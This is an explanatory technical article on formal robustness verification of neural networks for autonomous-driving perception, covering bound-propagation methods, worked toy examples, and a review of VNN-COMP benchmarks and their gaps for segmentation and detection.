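# Formal robustness verification benchmarks for semantic segmentation and object detection in autonomous driving

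## What it means to prove that a vision network is robust

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that the network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. In robustness verification, the most common form, the set contains all slightly changed versions of one input, such as a photograph with any faint noise added, and the condition is that the output does not change in some harmful way. Programs called verifiers attempt these proofs. Researchers compare verifiers on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of networks and conditions, most visibly in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition that began in 2020. Most of these benchmarks use small control networks or networks that classify small images. Few benchmarks exist for the larger networks with more complicated outputs that self-driving cars rely on.

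An image classifier returns one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. A semantic segmentation network does this for every pixel. On a street photograph of 1024 × 512 pixels, it makes 524,288 predictions, each from 19 classes such as road, car and person. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and the number of boxes varies from image to image. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then discards boxes that overlap a higher-scoring box. An object can therefore vanish from a detector's output either because its score falls below the threshold or because NMS suppresses its box. *Agent-OBJ* (2026), which attacks driving detectors with a pedestrian-like object in front of the car, counts both as misses.

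Small changes to the input can do this kind of damage. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) trained a segmentation network on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, and then computed a single noise pattern meant to erase pedestrians from its output. The pattern changed each colour value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, which a person notices only on close inspection. When they added it to photographs they hadn't used to compute it, 92% of the pixels that the network had labelled as pedestrian received a different label, while 86% of the remaining pixels kept theirs. The attack requires control over the digital image, and Metzen and colleagues did not try it on a real car.

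*AdROD* (2026) presents a defence against known attacks that hide real objects from driving detectors, but one variant may never switch on if the object carries a working adversarial patch from the moment it appears. Testing a defence against particular attacks doesn't show whether some other change to the input would succeed. A proof of robustness rules this out for the changes it covers.

### The verification question

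Proving that a network f is robust means showing that a property P(f(x)) holds for every input x in a perturbation set X. In *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) also phrase the problem in reverse, asking whether X contains a counterexample, an x for which P(f(x)) fails.

For a classifier and an image x₀ with correct label t, the usual X contains every image x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, meaning that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. P requires the score of t to exceed every other score. The margin, defined as the score of t minus the score of one rival class, can be treated as the network's single output. The network is robust against that rival exactly when the smallest margin over X is positive.

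Computing that smallest value is hard, but a proof needs only a provable lower bound on it that is positive. A negative bound is inconclusive, because the property may be false or the bound may be too low. Much of the technical work in this field is on finding higher lower bounds without too much computation.

A verifier can return three results. The property is *verified* if the program has proved it, *falsified* if the program has produced a counterexample, and *unknown* if neither happened within the time limit. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as verified, and *complete* if it settles every case when it has enough time. A program that always answers "unknown" is perfectly sound, so soundness alone is worth little. And a complete verifier still answers "unknown" quite often, because somebody has to set a time limit. (Both definitions assume exact arithmetic, which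 computers do not use; that trouble comes later.)

Testing can't cover all of X, even when only one number varies. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) gives such a case, in which the number is the image's rotation angle. Suppose we test a million evenly spaced angles between 0° and 90° and the classifier is right at every one. It could still fail at an angle between 30° and 30.00009°. If the pixel values vary instead, a colour photograph has over a million numbers to vary at once.

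### A proof by hand

The basic method is interval bound propagation. Given a range for each input, it computes a range for each value in the first layer, from those a range for each value in the second, and so on to the output. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between −1 and 1. So X is the square around x₀ = (0, 0) with ε = 1. The network has two hidden units and one output:

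- z₁ = 2x₁ and a₁ = max(0, z₁)
- z₂ = x₂ − x₁ and a₂ = max(0, z₂)
- y = 3.5 − a₁ − a₂

The function max(0, z), called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The property is y > 0, and it holds because the smallest value of y on the square is 1.5, which occurs at points such as (1, 0).

Since x₁ lies in [−1, 1], z₁ lies in [−2, 2]. The difference x₂ − x₁ also lies in [−2, 2]. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of each range gives the range of its output, which is [0, 2] for both a₁ and a₂. The network's output therefore lies between 3.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.5 and 3.5. The lower bound is negative, so the proof fails.

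It fails because interval arithmetic doesn't track how both ranges depend on x₁. For a₁ to reach 2, x₁ must be 1, but for a₂ to reach 2, x₁ must be −1. The method subtracts both maxima anyway, as if x₁ could take both values at once. Its advantage is speed. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) put the computation at about two ordinary runs of the network, because a linear layer needs only two matrix multiplications, one for the midpoints of the ranges and one for their half-widths.

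The remedy is to split the problem into two cases, one for inputs that turn the first unit off (z₁ ≤ 0) and one for inputs that turn it on (z₁ ≥ 0).

- **Unit off.** Then x₁ lies in [−1, 0] and a₁ = 0. The range of z₂ is [−1, 2], so a₂ is at most 2 and y is at least 1.5.
- **Unit on.** Then x₁ lies in [0, 1] and a₁ is still at most 2. But z₂ now lies in [−2, 1], so a₂ is at most 1 and y is at least 3.5 − 2 − 1 = 0.5.

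Both bounds are positive, and every point of the square belongs to one of the two cases. The property is verified.

This method is called branch and bound. It computes a bound and, where the bound is too loose, splits the case and bounds each part again. If one part had contained a point with y ≤ 0, that point would have falsified the property and ended the search. The method is complete for ReLU networks because the splitting eventually ends. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is a linear function on a region with flat sides, and its exact minimum is easy to compute.

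The choice of which unit to split first affects how much the bounds improve. If the verifier had split the second unit first, the condition z₂ ≥ 0 would mean x₂ ≥ x₁, which cuts the square along its diagonal. Each input on its own could still be anything from −1 to 1, so the interval bounds would not improve and the bound for this half would stay at −0.5. In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) give another two-unit example, where splitting one unit closes a branch at once and splitting the other closes neither branch. They then train a program to choose the splits.

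### Linear bounds

A tighter method tracks how each value depends on the inputs. It replaces the fixed numbers at the ends of a range with linear functions, one below the true value and one above. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced a version called CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and a family of methods now builds on it.

Linear layers need no approximation, because a linear function of a linear function is linear, but ReLUs do. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. On that range, the ReLU's graph lies on or below the straight line joining its end points, u(z − l)/(u − l), and on or above any line αz with α between 0 and 1. The verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with the upper or lower line, whichever keeps the final result a valid bound, until the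 bound depends only on the inputs.

In the small network both units have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is ½z + 1. Both enter the output with a minus sign, so a lower bound on y needs their upper lines:

y ≥ 3.5 − (½z₁ + 1) − (½z₂ + 1) = 1.5 − ½z₁ − ½z₂

Putting in z₁ = 2x₁ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁ gives

y ≥ 1.5 − ½x₁ − ½x₂

The smallest value of the right-hand side on the square is 0.5, at (1, 1), so this method proves the property without a split. It improves on interval arithmetic by keeping the connection between the two units, whose x₁ terms, −x₁ and +½x₁, partly cancel.

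Changing the constant from 3.5 to 2.8 makes the problem harder. The property is still true, but neither linear bounds alone nor a single split with intervals is enough to prove it. Combining linear bounds with a single split is enough.

| Method | Lower bound on y, constant 3.5 | Lower bound on y, constant 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| Intervals, first unit split | 0.5 | −0.2 |
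| Linear bounds | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Linear bounds, first unit split | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| True minimum | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The standard design today combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the leading verifiers for standalone networks this way, with many cases running in parallel on graphics processors. One of the two refinements that made this design work well is to tune the slopes α of the lower lines by gradient steps. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but some give tighter bounds than others.

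The other deals with the diagonal cut. Plain linear bounds, like intervals, cannot use a condition such as x₂ ≥ x₁. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds this condition using a multiplier β ≥ 0. On the branch where z ≥ 0, subtracting βz from the output cannot raise it. A lower bound on the reduced expression over all of X is therefore also a lower bound on the output in that branch, and the verifier can use gradient steps to search for the β that makes this bound highest. It ran up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with a general linear-programming solver. Its descendant, α,β-CROWN, took first place in VNN-COMP 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

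Even with better slopes, a method that approximates each ReLU separately has limited precision. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. Bounds that relate several units can exceed this limit, but each bound takes more computation. Shmuel and Katz compute such bounds for only a few selected units, which helped their verifier solve 49% more queries on small digit classifiers.

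### Why unstable units drive the cost

A ReLU needs an approximation only if its input can change sign over the perturbation set X. If its input stays positive over all of X, it acts as the identity, and if its input stays negative, it outputs zero. In both cases the unit is linear and is called *stable*. An *unstable* unit may be on or off, depending on where in X the network's input lies. Both units of the small network are unstable on the large square. If the square shrinks to ε = 0.1 around the point (0.5, 0), z₁ stays within [0.8, 1.2] and z₂ stays within [−0.7, −0.3]. Both units are then stable, so the network is y = 3.5 − 2x₁ on the smaller square, and even the interval bounds are exact.

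Each unstable unit loosens the bounds and is another candidate for splitting. U unstable ReLUs have up to 2^U combinations of on and off, which *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives as the worst case for any exact verifier that works by distinguishing them. Each unit that a verifier can show to be stable therefore halves the worst case. The problem is NP-complete for networks of this type, so no known method avoids exponential growth in general.

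The size of a network is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 are unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 that are all unstable. To test this idea, they added a term to the training objective that rewards stable units, and exact verification became 4 to 13 times faster. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) includes the unstable fraction in its difficulty profile for verification problems, along with the size of the margin and the looseness of the interval bounds.

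Driving networks have many unstable ReLUs mainly because their images are large. The segmentation network that Metzen and colleagues attacked builds on VGG16, a standard image network whose first layer has 64 channels at full resolution. On a 1024 × 512 image, that layer alone has about 33 million ReLUs. Even if 99% of them were stable, more than 300,000 would be unstable. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) put the limit for verifiers based on constraint solving at around 100,000 ReLUs in the whole network. Bound propagation can handle larger networks, but the gap explains why so much work on driving networks provides less than a proof.

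### Proofs, statistical certificates and failed attacks

Papers on robustness report three kinds of evidence, and two of them are easy to overinterpret. The small network can illustrate the difference. Changing its constant again, to 1.99, makes the property y > 0 false, because the output at (1, 0) is −0.01. The inputs that violate the property fill about 0.25% of the square.

If a sound verifier reports that a network satisfies a property P on a set of images X, then no image in X violates P, even one chosen by an attacker. The proof does not cover images outside X, and it is only as useful as P.

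An attack searches for a counterexample, usually by following the gradient of the output. Finding one proves that the network is not robust, since anyone can run the network on that input to check, but a failed search proves nothing. For example, a gradient search on the small network never moves if it starts at (−0.5, −0.8), because both units are off there and the gradient is zero. The same happens from any starting point in an eighth of the square. Serious attacks restart from many points, but they can still miss counterexamples. Gowal and colleagues show a small digit classifier on which a standard attack with 200 steps and 10 restarts failed. The network still correctly classified the worst image the attack found as an "eight", but exhaustive search found an image within the same ε that the network classified as a "two".

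A statistical certificate relies on random sampling and holds with a stated probability, but certificates differ considerably in what they guarantee. The simplest kind checks a property at random points drawn from X. If the property holds at all of 1,000 points, one may conclude with 95% confidence that violations fill less than 0.3% of X. This conclusion is correct for the small network, but a counterexample still exists, and 1,000 draws would miss every violation about 8% of the time. Such a certificate is useful for assessing robustness to random sensor noise but provides very little information about robustness to an adversary, who doesn't choose points at random.

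Other statistical certificates cover every input in X, but the claim as a whole holds only with some probability. A later section discusses the main example, randomized smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over added noise. Some other methods give guarantees that depend on assumptions about the samples. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses sampling to narrow the bounds of CROWN-type methods, and a central step assumes that the extremes of the sampled values follow a particular family of distributions. Zhang and colleagues do not count a robustness score called CLEVER as a certificate. It also relies on the statistics of extremes, but it yields only an estimate, not a certified bound.

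An image is robust if the network labels it correctly and no change within ε alters the label. Xiao and colleagues point out that the share of test images that survive an attack is an upper limit on the share that are robust, while the share with a proof is a lower limit. Images that survive the attack but have no proof remain undecided. A wide gap between the two limits can result from a weak attack, a weak verifier or a short time limit.

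All three kinds of evidence concern one input at a time. Gowal and colleagues reported a verified error rate of 2.23% for handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, on images scaled from 0 to 1. Their verifier produced separate proofs of robustness for 9,777 of the 10,000 test digits. None of those proofs covers a newly written digit. We can expect a similar success rate on new digits from the same source, but that is a statistical inference from a sample, and it weakens as the new images differ more from the test images. Similarly, a proof about one photograph of a junction does not extend to the next frame from the same camera unless that frame lies in X.

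## The verification benchmarks that exist

VNN-COMP is the natural place to look for benchmarks on driving networks because its organisers publish the networks, properties and results. The competition dates back to a workshop in 2019, according to its website. The seventh edition, held in Lisbon in July 2026, had 30 benchmarks, including two on object detection but none on semantic segmentation.

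### How the competition works

A benchmark is a set of related instances, each with one network, one property and one time limit. The proposer supplies the networks and properties as files, along with a program that generates instances from a random seed. Tool authors fix their settings before the organisers publish the final instances, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. This makes it harder to tune a verifier to the particular images it will be tested on.

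The proposer also sets the time limits, which are capped at a total of six hours per benchmark. Ladner and colleagues give two examples: six instances of one hour each, or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. Difficult networks therefore tend to come with few instances. The 2026 benchmark on traffic signs has 45 instances of up to eight minutes, while one on small sentence classifiers has 1,080 instances of 20 seconds. The cap is not strict, since in 2026 the limits totaled 15 hours for a benchmark on aircraft taxiing and 11.5 hours for one on power grids.

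Tools also spend time loading software and starting a graphics processor, which has little to do with the quality of the verifier. The organisers measure this overhead on tiny networks and adjust the time limits for it. In 2026 it ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds per tool. The longest overhead is more than half of a 20-second limit but negligible over an hour.

All verifiers run on rented cloud machines of about equal cost. In 2026 each team could choose a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, or either of two machines with a GPU but fewer virtual processors. Ten of the 13 tools ran on the machine whose GPU has 24 GB of memory. This limit matters for driving benchmarks because a verifier must fit the network and its bounds into that memory or work in smaller pieces, which is slower.

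These machines cost around three dollars an hour in 2022 (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*). At that price, running one verifier to every time limit in the 2026 edition would cost about $440, and running all 13 would cost nearly $6,000. The organisers have now published their evaluation software so that teams can rehearse on their own servers.

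The teams that enter a verifier also choose the benchmarks by vote. A benchmark goes into the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it. If it gets fewer votes, but at least one, it goes into the extended track, which is ranked separately. Since this system began in 2024, every proposed benchmark has received at least one vote.

The teams that vote on benchmarks often propose them too. In 2026 at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks came from groups that also entered a verifier, and the team behind the winner, α,β-CROWN, contributed to seven of them. These groups know best which problems are difficult, but they also have a reason to prefer networks that their own tools can load. A newcomer who proposes a large detector has to persuade several competing teams to support its layers and output format, usually within a few weeks. The schedule in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*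 (Wooding, 2026) allowed eleven weeks from the announcement to the deadline for new benchmarks, three more until the vote, and about a month after that for teams to finish their tools.

### The two file formats

A benchmark stores its networks in ONNX, a general exchange format that lists a network's operations and weights. A verifier can read the file without the software that trained the network, provided that it supports every operation in it. VNN-LIB, the format for properties, was a small subset of an older language for logic solvers in its first version. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. For the small network of the previous section, with two inputs between −1 and 1 and the property y > 0, a file in version 1.0 would look like this:

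```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (<= Y_0 0.0))
```

The first three lines declare the inputs and the output, the next four define the perturbation set, and the last one is the negation of the property. If a verifier proves that no input meets all the conditions, it returns "unsat" and the property is verified. If it finds an input that does, it returns "sat" and the property is falsified. For a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes, the file needs two bounds for every pixel value and then a list of 42 alternatives, one for each wrong sign that could score at least as high as the right one.

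Version 1.0 had no formal grammar and no standard program for reading it, so every team wrote its own reader and the tools disagreed about details. It could not express arithmetic between variables, and it could not refer to two networks or to two runs of the same network. Proposers worked around these limits by moving part of the property into the network:

- The aircraft-taxiing benchmark compares the network's output with a linear function of its input. Its proposers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output, followed by a layer that computes the comparison.
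- The power-grid benchmark needs sines and cosines to check physical constraints, so its proposers built the whole check into the network.
- The segmentation benchmark of 2022, called Carvana UNet, has a single output: the number of pixels that the network labels correctly.

These additions leave the original predictions unchanged, but they give the verifier more layers to bound and can introduce operations that some tools do not support.

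VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, removes most of these limits. It has a formal grammar, strict types, and standard readers for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. Properties can now contain nonlinear arithmetic and refer to several networks. The arithmetic is more useful for detection, because the position of a predicted box is usually judged by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by the area they jointly cover. Requiring a minimum IoU means comparing products of box coordinates, which version 1.0 could not express. References to several networks would allow a property such as "the compressed detector in the car finds every object that the full detector finds".

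Writing such a property down does not make it easier to prove. In 2026 all 24 regular benchmarks came in both version 1.0 and version 2.0 of the format, and tools fell back on the 1.0 file when the 2.0 file contained a construct they did not support. Only four benchmarks, all in the extended track, came solely in version 2.0. The organisers aim to drop version 1.0 in 2027.

### From 2020 to 2026

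The first edition of the competition used well-known problems: classifiers for MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), classifiers for CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes), and ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden units. When researchers first verified these networks, some properties took days to check, and some checks never finished. ACAS Xu is still in the competition, and in 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 instances, each in less than two minutes.

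By 2022 the networks were much larger. That year's edition included VGG16, an image network with 138 million parameters and 13.6 million units, which Metzen and colleagues' segmentation network builds on. Its size makes verifiers look more capable than they were, because the instances ranged from changes to a single pixel up to changes to all 150,528 input values. When only a few pixels can vary, most units in the network are likely to be stable.

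The same year, two engineers at the car maker Changan proposed the only segmentation benchmark, Carvana UNet, as a first step towards verifiers that can handle more practical networks than image classifiers. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) does not list it among the scored benchmarks of 2023. No segmentation benchmark appears in the 2024 edition, covered in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), or in 2025 or 2026. From 2024 onwards the teams scored every proposed benchmark, so segmentation was absent from the competition altogether.

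| Edition | Verifiers ranked | Scored benchmarks | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11 | 12 | Carvana UNet | none |
| 2023 | 7 | 10 | none | none |
| 2024 | 8 | 20 | none | Yolo, CCTSDB |
| 2025 | 7 | 25 | none | Yolo, CCTSDB |
| 2026 | 13 | 30 | none | Yolo, CCTSDB |

The two detection benchmarks have 2023 in their names but first counted towards a ranking in 2024, in the extended track. Yolo moved to the regular track in 2026, which means at least half of the teams voted for it. The vote is the clearest sign so far that verifier developers are willing to work on detection.

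Verifiers have improved along with the benchmarks. In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that tries one gradient attack and then linear bounds without splitting, settled 1,551, or 46%. Much of the collection has thus become easy, so new benchmarks with harder networks would also be useful to teams that don't work on autonomous driving.

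### What the 2026 edition contains

The 2026 edition has 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, with 3,618 instances in total. Sorted by task, they look like this:

| Task | Benchmarks | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection | yolo_2023 (72), cctsdb_yolo_2023 (39) | 111 |
| Semantic segmentation | none | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classification | traffic_signs_recognition_2023 | 45 |
| Other image classification | challenging_certified_training_2026, cifar100_2024, cora_2024, dist_shift_2023, metaroom_2023, tinyimagenet_2024, vggnet16_2022, vit_2023 | 1,030 |
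| Classification of sentences or malware | safenlp_2024, malbeware | 1,230 |
| Control and collision avoidance | acasxu_2023, adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear_2026, cersyve, isomorphic_acasxu_2026, linearizenn_2024, lsnc_relu, monotonic_acasxu_2026 | 488 |
| Predictions for machines, power grids and computer systems | collins_rul_cnn_2022, ml4acopf_2024, nn4sys | 325 |
| Image generation | cgan2026 | 21 |
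| Problems made to test or compare verifiers | relusplitter_2026, sat_relu, soundnessbench_2026, tllverifybench_2023 | 312 |
| Task not documented | collins_aerospace_benchmark (6), smart_turn_multimodal_2026 (50) | 56 |

Detection accounts for 3% of the instances, but this is a crude measure because the sentence classifiers, whose networks have only 30 inputs, account for 30%. The proposers allotted detection 7% of the total time (9.8 of 147.5 hours). The ranking weights all benchmarks within a track equally, so the 72 Yolo instances count as much as the 1,080 sentence instances.

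The Collins Aerospace benchmark may be a third detection benchmark. It has 1.2 million inputs, about as many as a colour image of 640 × 640 pixels, and 1.8 million parameters, which would both suit a small detector. But the organisers have never received a description from its proposers, so the table leaves it out of the detection count. If it is a detector, detection has 117 instances, and this benchmark has by far the largest image in the competition. The Yolo network takes images of 52 × 52 pixels, and a street photograph of 1024 × 512 pixels has nearly 200 times as many input values as those.

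The traffic-sign classification benchmark is the one most clearly about driving. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan trained three networks to sort German road signs into 43 classes. Most of the weights are either +1 or −1, which keeps the networks small enough for the limited computers in a car. For each network, they drew three test images and allowed every pixel value to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. This gives 45 instances, but they cover only nine pairs of network and image.

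In 2023, no verifier proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 42. The networks correctly label between 82% and 96% of German traffic signs in unaltered images, so the benchmark is a good example of how little can be inferred about robustness from ordinary accuracy. It's less useful for comparing proof methods, because a tool could score well with a strong attack alone.

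The image-generation benchmark is also related to driving. It joins a network that produces a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance ahead to a second network that estimates the distance from that image. The property requires the estimate to stay close to the requested distance. Verifiers do well because the joined network has only five inputs (the distance and four numbers that vary the scene), and the two best settled 20 of the 21 instances. A proof covers only the images that the first network can produce, which may not include a real photograph of the same scene.

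The overview table of the 2026 report gives wrong figures for Yolo, which could mislead anyone planning a detection benchmark. It lists between 22,000 and 37 million parameters and between 1 and 308 inputs. These are almost exactly the figures for NN4Sys, a benchmark on database and video-streaming software, so somebody probably copied that row and forgot to change it. Yolo has a single network rather than a range of sizes, and its 52 × 52 colour images have 8,112 values. The same row appears in the 2024 and 2025 reports. The overview table also still places Yolo in the extended track, while the statistics table places it in the regular one. The statistics table is right, because α,β-CROWN earned 2,344 points in the regular track. At a maximum of 100 points per benchmark, that score requires at least 24 benchmarks, which is the number the statistics table lists there with Yolo included.

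### Benchmarks outside VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP benchmarks cover a single pass through a network, but a car acts on its network's output, which changes the network's next input. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition on verifying computer-controlled physical systems, has had a category for neural network controllers since 2019. In one of its standard problems, adaptive cruise control, a small network sets the acceleration of a car that follows another car, and the verifier must prove that the gap never becomes too short over several seconds. Errors in the bounds accumulate from step to step, which makes this hard even for networks with a few dozen units. The controller receives the distance and the speeds as numbers rather than camera images, so the proof assumes that perception works.

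The aircraft-taxiing benchmark in VNN-COMP shows one way to include the camera. It builds on *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021), which placed an image generator in front of the controller that steers the aircraft from images. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line, and two numbers for variations in the scene. A verifier could use such a network in a closed loop, though again the result would hold only for images that the generator can produce.

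Leaderboards for certified classifiers compare networks and training methods, whereas VNN-COMP compares verifiers. They fix the dataset and the perturbation, and rank entries by the share of test images that are both correctly classified and provably robust. Li, Xie and Li maintain one alongside their survey *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2023). RobustBench, which is better known, ranks classifiers by the share of images they still classify correctly under a fixed set of attacks, so its figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy rather than proven values.

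Figures that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University published with a new VNN-COMP benchmark give an idea of the current verified robustness of networks that assign one label per image. His best network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 labels 84% of test images correctly and is proven robust on 66%. At ε = 8/255, the best figures for a single network are 57% and 35%. On 64 × 64 pixel images in 200 classes, with ε = 1/255, they are 42% and 28%.

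The same data show why such rankings depend on the verifier. A wider version of the first network was proved robust on only 60% of the images, six points fewer than the original. But α,β-CROWN left 14% of the wider network's properties undecided after 1,000 seconds each, compared with 7% for the original, so the wider network may be the more robust of the two. This problem would be worse for segmentation networks, where a verifier may leave many pixels of each image undecided.

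Driving perception has many robustness benchmarks, but they measure accuracy on particular altered images and prove nothing about other alterations. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues applied 15 types of corruption, including snow, fog and motion blur, at five strengths to three image datasets, including Cityscapes. Standard detectors fell to between 30% and 60% of their original performance. Kamann and Rother tested segmentation models in a similar way in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2020), using almost 400,000 altered images. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) covers both tasks and includes gradient-based attacks as well as corruptions.

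These benchmarks run on full-size networks and full-size photographs, because testing one altered image takes only one pass through the network. A detector that works in fog at all five tested strengths could still fail at a strength in between, just as a classifier can fail between two tested rotation angles. Only the failures carry over to verification, where an altered image that violates an instance's property is a counterexample if it lies inside the perturbation set.

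## Which changes to the input a benchmark covers

Most image benchmarks in VNN-COMP let every pixel value change by up to the same small amount. Fog changes a photograph by much more than that, so a benchmark about fog, blur or a moving camera needs a different perturbation set. In the table, x₀ is the original photograph, represented as n values between 0 and 1, and x is a changed version of it. The function clip replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

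| Change | Perturbation set | Numbers that vary | Example on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball | ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε | n | Faint sensor noise, or an attacker who can edit the digital image |
| ℓ2 ball | ‖x − x₀‖₂ ≤ r | n | Noise with a limit on its total strength |
| Patch | x = x₀ outside a region S, any values inside S | 3 per pixel of S | A sticker on a sign, dirt on the lens |
| Brightness and contrast | x = clip((1 + c)x₀ + b), with b and c in given ranges | 2 | A change in exposure |
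| Blur | x = x₀ ∗ K, where the kernel K averages neighbouring pixels | 1 or more | Vibration, poor focus |
| Rotation and shift | x(p) = x₀(T⁻¹(p)), where T rotates and shifts the image | 3 | A camera that sits crooked in its mount |
| Camera motion | The same formula, where T is the change of viewpoint | Up to 6 | A bump, or a sign seen from another angle |
| Generated weather or lighting | x = G(x₀, z), where G is a neural network and z lies in a given set | The length of z | Rain, dusk |

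The ℓ∞ ball is a box with a separate range for each value, which suits both bound propagation and the VNN-LIB format. The ℓ2 ball limits the sum of the squared changes, so a few values can change a lot if the rest hardly move. For a 1024 × 512 colour photograph, an ℓ2 ball needs a radius of 4.92 to contain the ℓ∞ ball with ε = 1/255, and that radius is large enough to turn eight black pixels white. Randomized smoothing usually certifies ℓ2 balls, but VNN-LIB 1.0 cannot express them because it has no products of variables.

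A patch in a known position is also a box, since the pixels inside it range from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed. But the position is not known in advance, and a patch of 32 × 32 pixels fits into the same photograph in 477,633 positions, each with its own box. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) addresses patches with an incomplete method, which may fail to prove that a robust network is robust. Certificates for segmentation networks handle the unknown position differently, as a later section describes.

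Some benchmarks allow only small changes to selected pixels. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) perturbs 6,192 bright pixels of a street photograph, about 1% of the image, with a magnitude of 5/255. It's hard to think of a hazard that would affect just those pixels, so a benchmark like this tests the verification method more than the network.

### A brightness change as a standard instance

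A change in exposure affects all pixels together, which a box cannot express because it gives each pixel a separate range. Extra layers in front of the network can instead compute the changed photograph from a few parameters. These parameters become the only inputs, so an ordinary verifier can work on the combined network.

Take an image with two pixels, one at 0.6 and one at 0.4, and a network that detects the edge between them: y = p₁ − p₂ − 0.1. The property is y > 0. The brightness b may change by up to 0.2 in either direction. Mohapatra and colleagues show that clipping needs only two ReLUs per pixel, so the extra layers compute

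- p₁ = max(0, 0.6 + b) − max(0, b − 0.4)
- p₂ = max(0, 0.4 + b) − max(0, b − 0.6)

The property file now mentions a single input:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 -0.2))
(assert (<= X_0 0.2))
(assert (<= Y_0 0.0))
```

The photograph itself has moved out of this file and into the weights of the network, so every photograph needs its own network file.

For b between −0.2 and 0.2, all four ReLUs are stable, so the layers reduce to p₁ = 0.6 + b and p₂ = 0.4 + b. The b cancels in the output, which is always 0.1. Linear bounds give this result without splitting the range of b. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.3 because it treats the ranges of p₁ and p₂, [0.4, 0.8] and [0.2, 0.6], as independent. If the verifier splits the range of b into five equal parts, the interval lower bound for each part is 0.02, which verifies the property.

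Without the extra layers, the benchmark would have to give each pixel its own range. The resulting box contains the image (0.4, 0.6), in which the edge is reversed, although no change of brightness can reverse it. Since y = −0.3 on that image, the property is false on the box and no verifier could prove it.

Larger changes can cause real failures. At b = −0.55 the darker pixel is clipped to zero and the lighter one is at 0.05, so y = −0.05. Clipping destroys the contrast that the network relies on, much as underexposure does in a camera. On a full-size photograph the clipping adds about 3.1 million ReLUs, but with |b| ≤ 0.2 only those for pixel values below 0.2 or above 0.8 can be unstable. A photograph taken at night would have many pixel values below 0.2.

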